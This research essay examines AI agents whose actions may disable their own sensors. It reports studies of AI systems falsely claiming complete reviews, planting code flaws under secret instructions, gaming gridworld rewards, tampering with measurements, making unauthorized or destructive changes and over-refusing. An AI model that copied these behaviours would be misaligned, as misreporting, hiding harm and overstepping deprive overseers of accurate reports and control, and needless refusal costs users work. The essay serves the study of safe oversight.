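The target α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η is the step size. A loss makes the agent more cautious, and a step without a loss makes it slightly less cautious.

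Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the overseers score every other action differently from the baseline. A large enough weight then always makes the agent choose the baseline. If the overseers score a harmful action the same as the baseline, no weight can rule it out.

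The method was tested on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, and on about half the issues the model had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw only a few files from the project and scored each fix. The least thorough fix was the baseline.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes with a planted flaw | Fixes that passed the tests |
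|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rates stayed close to their targets, but in this test the rule received the true loss every time because the researchers knew which fixes contained a flaw. Overman and Bayati list this access to the true loss as a limitation.

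#### What a hidden loss does to the weight

Under the update rule, an agent becomes less cautious after an action that causes harm and also hides it, although Overman and Bayati don't draw this conclusion. If η is 1 and α is 0.1, an observed loss adds 0.9 to the weight and a step without a loss subtracts 0.1, so nine steps without a loss cancel one observed loss. When an action hides the loss it causes, the log shows zero and the weight falls by 0.1.

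This example uses an old building where half of all holes hit a pipe, because at the usual leak rate fast drilling would just meet a 10% target. In the old building, fast drilling averages 12 − 50 = −38 for the owner, and slow drilling averages 1. Each leak that nobody repairs counts as a loss of 1. Slow drilling can then serve as the baseline, since its alarm brings the plumber. An overseer that scores the chance of a sound pipe gives 1 to slow drilling and 0.5 to fast drilling, so Δ is 0.5. If the robot's own estimate U is the value of the hole, which is 12 for fast drilling and 6 for slow drilling, the robot drills slowly whenever λ is at least 12.

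The weight starts at 12. The robot drills one slow hole, the weight falls to 11.9, and the robot switches to fast drilling. If an inspector reports every leak, the first leak pushes the weight back above 12, and the robot drills several slow holes. In the long run, about one hole in five is fast and one in ten ends in an unrepaired leak, which is the rate the target allows. Without the inspector, the robot never drills slowly again. After 119 fast holes, the weight is zero and about 60 pipes are leaking, but the log contains no losses.

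The weight can fall below zero, which turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati prevented this in the software test by keeping the weight at or above zero.

Their analysis of imperfect feedback shows that random errors that average out to zero do little harm over time. A delay of up to D steps adds at most about D ÷ t to the average loss after t steps, so if someone finds every leak within 30 holes, the extra is at most about 0.03 after 1,000 holes. But errors that can all go in the same direction can raise the bound by as much as their full size. Logging a loss of 1 as 0 is an error of 1, which pushes the bound above 1 and makes it useless, because the average loss can't exceed 1 anyway. A more useful bound follows from the same proof. In the long run, the true loss rate is at most α plus the share of steps on which a loss goes unrecorded.

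#### Counting missing reports as losses

If the robot can tell a blank from a zero, the update rule can count each blank as a loss. Every fast hole then adds 0.9 to the weight and is followed by nine slow holes, so one hole in ten is fast. Half of the fast holes leak, so the rate of unrepaired leaks is 5%, which is below the target.

The drawback is that the rule limits blanks instead of harm. In a building with no pipes, the robot would still drill only one hole in ten fast, averaging 6.6 per hole instead of the possible 12. If there were no sensor at either speed, every hole would produce a blank and the only safe baseline would be doing nothing, so the robot would do nothing nine times out of ten.

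The problem is worse if the sensor is already dead and the rule counts blanks while the robot is idle. Doing nothing then counts as a loss, which breaks the assumption of a safe baseline, and the weight rises by 0.9 at every step. A hundred idle steps would add 90, and removing that would take 900 quiet steps with a working sensor. The rule should therefore count a blank only when it follows an action that could have done harm.

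The robot could instead log its estimated probability that the pipe is leaking. In the old building, that estimate is 0.5 after a fast hole, so the weight rises by 0.4, and four slow holes bring it back down. One hole in five is fast, and the rate of unrepaired leaks is 10%, the same as with an inspector. This works only if the estimates are right on average. A robot that still assumed a leak rate of 0.1 would log a loss of 0.1 after each fast hole, which equals the target. The weight would stop changing, and the robot would keep drilling fast while half of its holes leaked.

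## How to act cautiously before and after losing sight

A side-effect penalty changes the score an agent gives each action. A designer can instead keep the scores and change the rule the agent uses to choose among actions. The table applies four rules to a drilling robot that counts the owner's actual losses, has a sensor that misses nothing, and knows that fast drilling destroys it.

| Rule | Drill fast | Drill slowly | Do nothing | Choice |
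|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 2 | 5 | 0 | Drill slowly |
| Best worst case | −88 | −4 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Worst case only for harm the robot couldn't observe | −88 | 5 | 0 | Drill slowly |
| At most a 1% chance of unseen harm, then highest expected value | 10% chance, ruled out | 0% chance, worth 5 | 0% chance, worth 0 | Drill slowly |

Maximizing expected value works best if the robot's estimates are right. If it thinks leaks are half as common as they are, it values fast drilling at 7 and slow drilling at 5.5, so it drills fast and leaves the owner 3 worse off per wall.

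A robot that considers only the worst outcome needs no probabilities, so it would leave the wall alone even if only one hole in a million caused a leak. That choice depends on doing nothing being harmless. If the hole were for a gas detector, and leaving it undrilled could leave the owner 5 worse off, slow drilling would have the least bad worst outcome, so the robot would drill slowly.

Assuming the worst only about harm the robot can't observe resembles how Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm treats rewards it never observes. This approach gives a sensible answer here, but not when the sensor is slightly imperfect. If the sensor misses 5% of leaks, its silence no longer rules one out. A robot that assumes a missed leak at every hole where the sensor stays silent values slow drilling at about −85 and does nothing.

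The 1% cap allows slow drilling with that sensor, because the chance of an unseen leak is only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% per hole. But the risk accumulates, and after 100 slow holes the chance of at least one unseen leak is 39%. If the cap covered the whole job, the robot would have to stop after two holes. The cap also doesn't account for the size of the harm, so it would forbid an action with a 2% chance of leaving a hidden scratch.

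### Pessimism about the model

All four rules take the robot's model of its sensor for granted. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the worst case to the models themselves. Their agent is an idealized learner with a long list of possible worlds and a degree of belief in each. At each step:

1. It ranks the worlds by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
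2. It values each plan at the lowest expected reward the plan would earn in any of those worlds, and finds the plan with the highest such value.
3. It estimates what a mentor, such as a human expert, would achieve. If that looks better by a random margin, or if every plan has a lowest value of zero, the mentor chooses the action.
4. Otherwise, it follows its own plan.

Suppose the robot considers two worlds. In one, fast drilling cuts the sensor's power and is worth 2. In the other, the power stays on and fast drilling is worth 11. Slow drilling is worth 5 in both. A robot that maximizes expected value drills slowly only if it thinks a power cut is more than two-thirds likely. A robot that uses a β of 0.95 drills slowly even if it thinks a power cut is only 5% likely, because the other world alone no longer accounts for more than 95% of its belief.

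Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an "unprecedented event", something that has not happened before in its history. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent. The proof imagines a world identical to the real one until the event occurs, after which every reward is zero. Until then, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the agent favor the real world over the imagined one. If the agent's level of pessimism, β, is high enough, the imagined world stays among those it considers. Any plan that would cause the event at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers to the mentor.

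The chance that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the real world and c is the imagined world's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β has to be 0.9999999 to keep the chance of failure below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which in practice could raise w considerably.

The theorem defines an event as a pattern in the agent's actions and observations. A leak behind a dead sensor leaves no trace in that history, but drilling a fast hole does, so the theorem can cover the action that risks the leak. The protection lasts only until the first fast hole. If the mentor drills one and the robot receives a reward of 12, that reward rules out the imagined world in which fast drilling ends all reward.

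Pessimism may also help an agent that is unsure what its reward measures. The robot might not know whether its score tracks reported leaks or actual ones. Fast drilling is worth 12 if the score tracks reported leaks and 2 if it tracks actual leaks, while slow drilling is worth 5 either way. A robot that judges each option by its lower value drills slowly. Cohen and Hutter give a similar argument about agents that might seize control of their own reward, but they call it informal and don't claim that it settles the matter.

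The agent is a theoretical ideal. Computing its beliefs is intractable unless the set of worlds it considers is very simple, and that set has to include the real world. The proof establishes that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while deferring less and less often, but not how long this takes.

### Asking for help

Cohen and Hutter's agent consults its mentor mainly when the mentor might do better, but an agent can also ask because a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that sees a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these payoffs is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes a payoff, so the model suits cases where harm is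 hidden.

Their first result is that an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot always avoid catastrophe. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into many short stretches. In each stretch, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and knowing the safe action in one stretch doesn't help in the next. The agent has to guess in most stretches. Over a long enough run, its wrong guesses make catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor would never have caused one.

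Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's behavior must follow a pattern simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, and advice for one situation must be nearly as good in a similar one. The agent then works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers.
2. It picks a policy according to these weights and looks up the action that the policy recommends.
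3. It finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor advised that action.
4. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise, it acts.

The agent also asks the mentor at random now and then, to keep the weights accurate. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity test limits how bad each one is. As the run gets longer, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks shrink toward zero.

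Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but acts independently. A robot that destroyed its sensor on the first day would keep falling behind a mentor who hadn't. Kazemipour and colleagues' guarantee does not include this comparison.

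The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, an agent with one feature would ask on about 3% of a million steps, and an agent with ten features on about 53%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must measure similarity perfectly and see the whole state. A robot that can't see the wiring may find two walls identical even though only one has its sensor on the drill's circuit, so it would have no reason to ask.

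#### What to put in the question

Asking helps less when the person lacks information that the agent has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code that may delete some files for a user. The code is either legacy or modern, and the user's operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, with all four combinations equally likely. Only the assistant knows the type of code, and only the user knows the version. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

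| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval without saying which code it has, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average is 1. If it runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. But if it tells the user which code it has, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, which raises the average to 2.

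The drilling robot has the same choice. An owner who doesn't know about the wiring would value fast drilling at 11 and say yes to "Shall I drill fast?" The useful question is "Shall I drill fast, given that doing so will cut power to the leak sensor?"

#### Permission to quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler form of asking on 12 language models from 2025 and earlier. The 144 tasks involved simulated tools, including bank accounts and smart locks, and instructions that left out something important. The researchers told the models in one version that they could quit, and in another that they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

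The explicit instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mentioning the option to quit raised safety by only 0.17, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act". The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and scored slightly worse than before.

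The loss of helpfulness was small on these tasks but would probably be larger on ordinary work. The tasks were designed to be ambiguous and risky, and the models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with. On routine tasks, an agent that quit whenever it couldn't rule out a bad consequence would give up a lot of work it could have done safely.

### Filters that block actions

A filter can stop an agent from taking a dangerous action even if the agent's own rule would choose it. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, build one, called a shield, for agents that see only part of the state. The designer lists the unsafe states, and the shield then repeats four steps:

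1. It keeps a list of every state the world could be in, given what the agent has done and observed.
2. For each available action, it works out every state that could follow from any state on the list.
3. It blocks the action unless the agent could still be certain of avoiding every unsafe state from then on.
4. After the agent acts, it drops the states that couldn't have produced the new observation.

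Steps 1 and 2 require a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. If the list is complete, the agent never enters an unsafe state, even while it is still learning.

For the drilling robot, the result depends on what the designer calls unsafe. If the unsafe state is "the pipe leaks and the sensor has no power", the shield blocks fast drilling and allows slow drilling. If any leak is unsafe, the shield blocks both, however rare leaks are. If the robot arrives at a building where the sensor is already dead and the pipe might be leaking, the list of possible states includes an unsafe one from the start, so the shield can't guarantee anything.

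Tracking every possible list of states takes a lot of computation, because ten states can form 1,023 lists and 30 states can form more than a billion. Carr and colleagues therefore split a large problem into overlapping parts, build a shield for each, and allow only the actions that every relevant shield permits. In one test with 49,235 states, the usual method ran out of time, while the split version took about 77 minutes. Splitting doesn't help if the model is wrong, so a shield whose model leaves out the power cut would still let the robot drill fast.

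*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that can misperceive their state, such as a system that steers an airplane along a taxiway using camera images. The perception system outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%, and a safety filter called a shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. The 95% holds only if new images resemble those used for calibration. A camera that has just failed produces images unlike those, so the figure is least reliable when the agent is losing sight.

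Some shields allow the safest available action even when it is dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues instead apply one risk limit to every action, which lets them bound the total risk for an agent that perceives the state correctly. With a limit of 1% per action, the bound after 100 actions is still 63%. The uniform limit can also leave an agent with no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous control at that point, which is reasonable if the machine can stop safely or someone is ready to take over.

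#### Choosing where to look

If sensors are available but costly to use, an agent can choose its readings with safety in mind. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, design a monitor that chooses which sensor to query at each moment. It tries to minimize

average uncertainty about danger within k steps + α × cost of switching sensors

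with uncertainty measured in bits and α setting how much switching matters. Suppose the robot has made two holes, one with a 10% chance of a leak and one with a 0.1% chance, and has battery power for one reading. The uncertainties are 0.469 and 0.011 bits, so it should check the first hole.

Bits don't measure how severe a harm is, so a designer has to define "danger" to include only harms serious enough to justify a sensor reading. The method also assumes that the monitor's choices don't affect the system it watches, so it can ration a sensor's use but can't predict that the next action will destroy the sensor.

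### Checking, staging and a second channel

People who run servers and networks have long used precautions that don't require a complete model of the world. The most basic is to check that each change worked before making the next. Gemini CLI would have lost no files if it had checked that its new folder existed before moving anything. Less frequent checks limit the damage but don't prevent it. If each move overwrites the previous file, an agent that checks after every ten moves can lose nine files before it notices.

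Staging means making a change in a few places first. If an update breaks every server it reaches, trying it on one server out of 100 saves the other 99. If it breaks only one server in ten, a trial on a single server has a 10% chance of revealing the fault, and raising that chance to 90% takes 22 servers. The trial must also last long enough for the harm to appear, and the test servers need monitoring that the update can't switch off.

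A second channel helps if it still works after the action that breaks the main one. A battery-powered leak sensor that detected every leak would raise the value of fast drilling from 2 to 11. Without it, the owner's best option is slow drilling, worth 5, so the sensor is worth buying if it costs less than 6 per wall. A second sensor on the same circuit as the first would be worth nothing, because the drill would cut the power to both.

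### Changes that undo themselves

A network engineer who changes the settings on a distant router can easily block their own connection to it. They then can't see what went wrong or send a correction. Many routers offer a timed rollback for this situation, often under the name "commit confirmed". It works like this:

1. The router saves a copy of its current settings.
2. The engineer sends the new settings with a time limit, such as ten minutes.
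3. The router applies them and starts a timer.
4. The engineer opens a new connection and tests the router. The old connection isn't a good test, since it may survive a change that blocks new ones.
5. If everything works, the engineer sends a confirmation and the router keeps the new settings.
6. If no confirmation arrives in time, the router restores the saved copy.

The engineer doesn't have to foresee the lockout or even notice it, because losing access prevents the confirmation, and its absence triggers the repair. The same command would also work for a software agent, as long as it doesn't schedule the confirmation in advance.

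The method works only if the timer runs on something the change can't break. Even then, restoring old settings can't bring back deleted data or deliver messages customers lost in the meantime. The test also has to cover the harm that matters, because an agent that checks only whether it can log in will confirm a change that has cut off everyone else.

A water valve could use the same principle and close unless the leak sensor sends a "dry" message every minute. After fast drilling, the messages would stop and the valve would close whether or not the pipe leaked. If a needless shut-off loses 2, closing the valve after every hole loses 2.8 on average, so fast drilling is worth 12 − 2.8 = 9.2, which is better than slow drilling. If a needless shut-off loses 20, the average loss is 19 and fast drilling is worth −7. Leaving the water on is worth 2, so the automatic valve helps only if a needless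 shut-off loses less than 10.

### What to do once blind

An agent that has already lost sight of its effects should keep its last estimate of them until it gets other evidence. For the drilling robot after a fast hole, that estimate is a 10% chance of a leak. If a tenant is at home and would notice and report a leak within a day 80% of the time, a day without complaints lowers the probability to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2%. If the tenant is on vacation, the probability stays at 10%.

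The agent should also report that the outcome is unknown, not that the job is done. For example, the robot could report that it drilled the hole, that the leak sensor lost power during drilling, and that there is a 10% chance of an undetected leak. Finding a leak in time saves 90, so an owner who reads this should pay up to 9 for an immediate inspection. An owner who reads "done, no alarm" and assumes the sensor was working would put the chance of a leak at 0.55% or less and pay at most 0.5.

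An honest report can make fast drilling the better choice. If an inspector charges 3 and always arrives before the water does serious damage, drilling fast and then getting an inspection is worth 12 − 3 − 1 = 8.

#### No default is safe everywhere

When an agent can't observe its surroundings, whether stopping is safe depends on the situation. A Cruise car dragged a woman who was underneath it when it pulled over, and stopping in place would have spared her further injury. But a car that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train.

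| | Person trapped under the car | Car on a railway crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Avoids dragging the person | Train may hit the car |
| Pull over | Drags the person | Clears the crossing |

If the car can't tell these situations apart, it has to respond the same way to both, and either response does serious harm in one of them. More caution doesn't solve this. The car can only weigh how likely each situation is and how much harm each mistake would do.

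The car can usually tell them apart to some extent. A map and the car's last reliable position may show no railway nearby, and a recent impact makes a trapped person much more likely. A default should therefore depend on the agent's last reliable information, and designers should work it out in advance for each stage of a task. Closing the water valve is sensible in an empty office, but it could be disastrous if the same pipe supplies the fire sprinklers. A software agent that quits before moving any data does no harm, but if it quits halfway through, it may leave a database that neither the old program nor the new one can read.

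### The case against strict caution

Strict rules can lose far more than they save. Suppose only one hole in 1,000 causes a leak. A robot that assumes the worst about unseen harm still drills slowly, losing 6 on every wall. Over 1,000 walls it loses 6,000 and, on average, prevents one missed leak, which saves 90. People would have good reason to switch such a rule off, including in buildings where leaks are common.

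If an agent stops or undoes its last change whenever it loses sight, anyone who can blind it can trigger that response. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Someone could shut off a building's water by cutting the leak sensor's wire, and an attacker could make a router undo a security fix by blocking a confirmation message. If the agent carries on instead, an attacker can blind it to hide the damage the agent does. A second observation channel helps against both attacks, because the attacker has to block it too.

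These rules can fail when the agent doesn't foresee losing its sensor, which is the most serious objection to them. Suppose the robot is certain that the power will stay on. It then calculates that fast drilling is worth 11 on average and 12 − 10 = 2 at worst, with no chance of unseen harm. It would drill fast under all four rules in the first table, including the worst-case rule, under which it left the wall alone when its model was right.

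A shield with the same mistake in its model would allow fast drilling, and a robot that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations wouldn't ask if the wall looked ordinary. Cohen and Hutter's agent could still hold back if it gave enough weight to worlds in which fast drilling goes wrong. The battery sensor and the self-closing valve don't depend on the robot's predictions, but someone has to install them before the robot starts drilling.

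## How to test for the failure

To test how an agent handles harm it can't see, the tester has to know about that harm. A tester who relied only on the drilling robot's own sensor to detect leaks would record none after the robot drilled a hole quickly, and would give it a perfect score. The tester needs either an independent inspection or a simulation whose state they set.

Incident reports can't replace such a test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. But the collection leaves out any damage that nobody noticed.

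### A score the agent never receives

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) deals with the problem by using two scores in each of its small simulated worlds. The agent learns from the reward but never receives the second score, a performance function that measures what the designers actually wanted.

In one world, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent, while the performance function counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. One cell contains a bucket. An agent that steps there puts the bucket over its head and sees every tomato as watered. If it stayed there for all 100 steps of an episode, it would earn the maximum reward while about 95% of the tomatoes dried out. Staying there destroys its ability to observe whether the tomatoes are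 watered, because its view is the same whatever state they are in. Unlike the drilling robot, this agent can restore its view by stepping away.

In the absent-supervisor world, the shortest path to a goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent can tell when it is. Stepping on the tile reduces the agent's reward by 30 only if the supervisor is present, but the performance function subtracts 30 either way. This world tests whether an agent avoids harm that would go unreported. It doesn't test whether an agent would keep harm from being reported, because the agent doesn't cause the supervisor's absence.

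Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes, and both took the short path when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for avoiding a harm that didn't affect its reward. They also raise the objection that the test is unfair because the agent couldn't know that the bucket wasn't a sprinkler. They answer that designers want agents to follow the spirit of an objective, because any stated objective may be wrong.

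That objection is weaker for a language model, because the model can read that the owner wants healthy tomatoes and it has some idea of what a bucket over the head does. The 2017 results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use a hidden score, as in the Bottleneck grid world and the simulated kitchen. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses one for language-model agents doing office work. A program replays every change an agent made to emails, calendars and support tickets, and compares them with a list of what the user authorized, which the agent never sees. Across 201 tasks and 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorized change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question. On unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

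### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* tests the overseer's side of the problem with four text datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success when the outcome was a failure. In one, each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three, for instance by leaving an equally hard rock and overwriting the functions that report the other two.

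A detector trains on 5,000 simple programs whose measurements are always right and 20,000 harder ones whose measurements may be wrong. Among the harder programs, 40% are real successes and 10% are fake successes that pass every measurement, but the training data doesn't label which are which. The detector's score is the chance that it rates a random real success above a random fake one. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible score.

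These datasets can't show how often an agent would tamper, because researchers created the mismatches themselves and no agent makes any choices in them. The datasets also give the detector relevant evidence, since the program's code determines whether the diamond is still there. By contrast, the drilling robot's record of a quickly drilled hole is the same whether or not the pipe leaks, so a detector could flag the power cut but couldn't detect a leak.

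### Whether current agents look first

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents gather the necessary evidence before making a change. In 131 of the 656 cases, the agent should make exactly one change, such as refunding a duplicate charge. A program checks the order of the agent's steps, so a correct refund still fails if the agent never confirmed that the charge was a duplicate. They ran five models, each in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools). In the runs where agents attempted the change, they did so before gathering the necessary evidence 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and harness. Agents that gathered the evidence first usually made the right change.

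Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the cases and reran three of the agents. This is the closest of these tests to a dead sensor. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than before, but still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent queried the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before acting. A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect, but with only 43 cases, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

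*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to carry out one and wrong to carry out the other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models did 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have done.

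Some agents canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. The models were also no better at holding back on tasks that would change something than on requests for information.

Newer models may be more careful. Claude Opus 4.7 came second in this test, at 59.4%, and Anthropic reports that its successor, Opus 4.8, takes far fewer reckless and destructive actions.

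Agents can also check better than they do by default. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Ok (2026) had agents predict the effect of each change, suggest specific ways the prediction could be wrong, and test those suggestions without changing anything. On difficult tasks in simulated phone and shopping apps, this raised the success rate by 15 to 25 percentage points over the strongest alternative. The procedure would help the drilling robot if the robot suggested that the drill might cut the sensor's power.

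### Whether their reports are accurate

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and describe how they had done the review. The five tasks included auditing a billing service and checking mathematical proofs. Every collection fit within the models' memory limits, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents to cheat. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line that appeared only in that file.

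In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 53% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27%, and admitted it in the rest. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

The rates apply to demanding reviews, because Smyth and colleagues found that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. The agents could also have read the unopened files, so they hadn't destroyed their own ability to observe. Even so, the results are a bad sign for the drilling robot's report, because an agent that doesn't disclose an unopened file it could easily have identified may also not disclose an unobserved leak.

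Grading such reports requires access to the facts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* asked five language models to judge from an agent's transcript whether the agent had completed a customer-service task. The judges were only slightly better than chance at separating false claims of success from real successes, partly because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. Smyth and colleagues also used a language-model judge but gave it the list of unopened files, so it only had to compare the report with the list.

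### A test built for this failure

In these tests of language-model agents, something other than the agent's own action removes its view. A tester could instead use pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the risky action also disables the sensor. For the drilling robot, the leak sensor has its own battery in one version and shares the drill's circuit in the other. In each version, the tester decides beforehand whether the drill will hit a pipe. The table shows what happens after the robot drills a hole quickly.

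| | Drill hits a pipe | Drill hits no pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor has its own battery | Alarm; result is 2; accurate report is "leak" | Silence; result is 12; accurate report is "no leak" |
| Sensor shares the drill's circuit | Silence; result is −88; accurate report is "unknown" | Silence; result is 12; accurate report is "unknown" |

The tester should mark "no leak" as wrong in both cells of the bottom row. In the right-hand cell the answer happens to be true, but the robot has no evidence for it.

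One measure is how often the agent takes the risk of drilling fast. With the battery sensor, fast drilling is worth 11 and slow drilling 5, so a good agent drills fast. With the shared circuit, fast drilling is worth only 2, so a good agent drills slowly. An agent that drills fast equally often in both versions is ignoring what happens to its sensor. If the agent cannot examine the wall, its choice shouldn't depend on whether there is a pipe. If its choice does depend on this, something in the task is revealing whether the pipe is there.

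One test is whether the agent looks before it acts. Suppose the robot can consult plans that show whether the drill would hit a pipe, but doing so lowers its reward by 1. With the shared circuit, it can then drill fast where there's no pipe and leave the other walls alone, which raises the expected value from 5 to 0.9 × 12 − 1 = 9.8. With the battery sensor, consulting the plans lowers the expected value from 11 to 10. So a good agent consults the plans when it is about to lose its sensor and not otherwise.

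The tester must ensure that a careless agent would fail the measure. *PolicyGuide* (2026) measures how often agents change something without a required lookup, counting only successfully completed tasks. On retail tasks, the rate was 35% with one safeguard and 47% with another. On telecom tasks, the measure was too easy to satisfy, so the rate was zero for all three main systems compared.

The tester compares the robot's report with the table. For the shared circuit, the robot should also report why the outcome is unknown.

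One measure is **how much work the robot gives up**, because without it a robot that never drilled would look ideal. The clearest case is a wall with no pipe and a battery sensor, where a robot that drills slowly gives up 6 and one that refuses to drill gives up 12.

The same test can also show whether an agent prefers actions that disable its sensor. Suppose a slow hole is worth 12.5, so slow drilling averages 11.5. That beats fast drilling in both versions, so a good agent always drills slowly. But an agent that counts only reported leaks values fast drilling at 11 with the battery sensor and 12 with the shared circuit, so it would drill fast only with the shared circuit, where doing so disables the sensor.

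A tester might have a software agent change the firewall rules on a company's server. The fast command replaces all the rules at once and may cut off customers. In one version of the test, it also cuts the agent's only connection, while in the other the agent has a second connection that survives. The tester has to record the result from outside the server, or the command could prevent the tester from seeing it too. The tests in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed two recording systems because a log of shell commands missed changes that agents made with built-in editing tools.

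Ordinary instructions can serve as realistic test tasks. OpenAI notes in its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex that "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" can lead a coding agent to run commands that destroy data.

#### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent takes the risky action in 10% of runs in one version and 20% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

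n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8))² ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 199

runs of each version, or about 400 in total. The 0.15 is the average of the two rates. The tester can divide each 199 between walls with and without pipes, since the robot can't tell them apart when it makes its choice. Rarer failures take far more runs, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 per version.

The formula assumes the runs are independent. Running one task 199 times mostly shows how the agent handles that task. If the tester runs each task 20 times and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, to about 955 per version. It's better to write many different tasks and use each one once in each version. Pairing the results can reduce the number needed. If every task that goes wrong in the 10% version also goes wrong in the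 other, about 77 pairs are enough.

Testing the reports takes extra runs, because a robot can misreport a fast hole only if it drilled one. If the robot drills fast in 20% of runs, 199 runs would produce only about 40 reports to check. The tester could instead start some runs just after a fast hole and ask the robot to finish the job and report on it.

### What could distort the results

#### Hints in the prompt

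An agent may avoid a harmful action only because of a warning in the prompt. Qu and colleagues gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt included a statement of what it was allowed to touch, but it did in 17.1% of the scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement.

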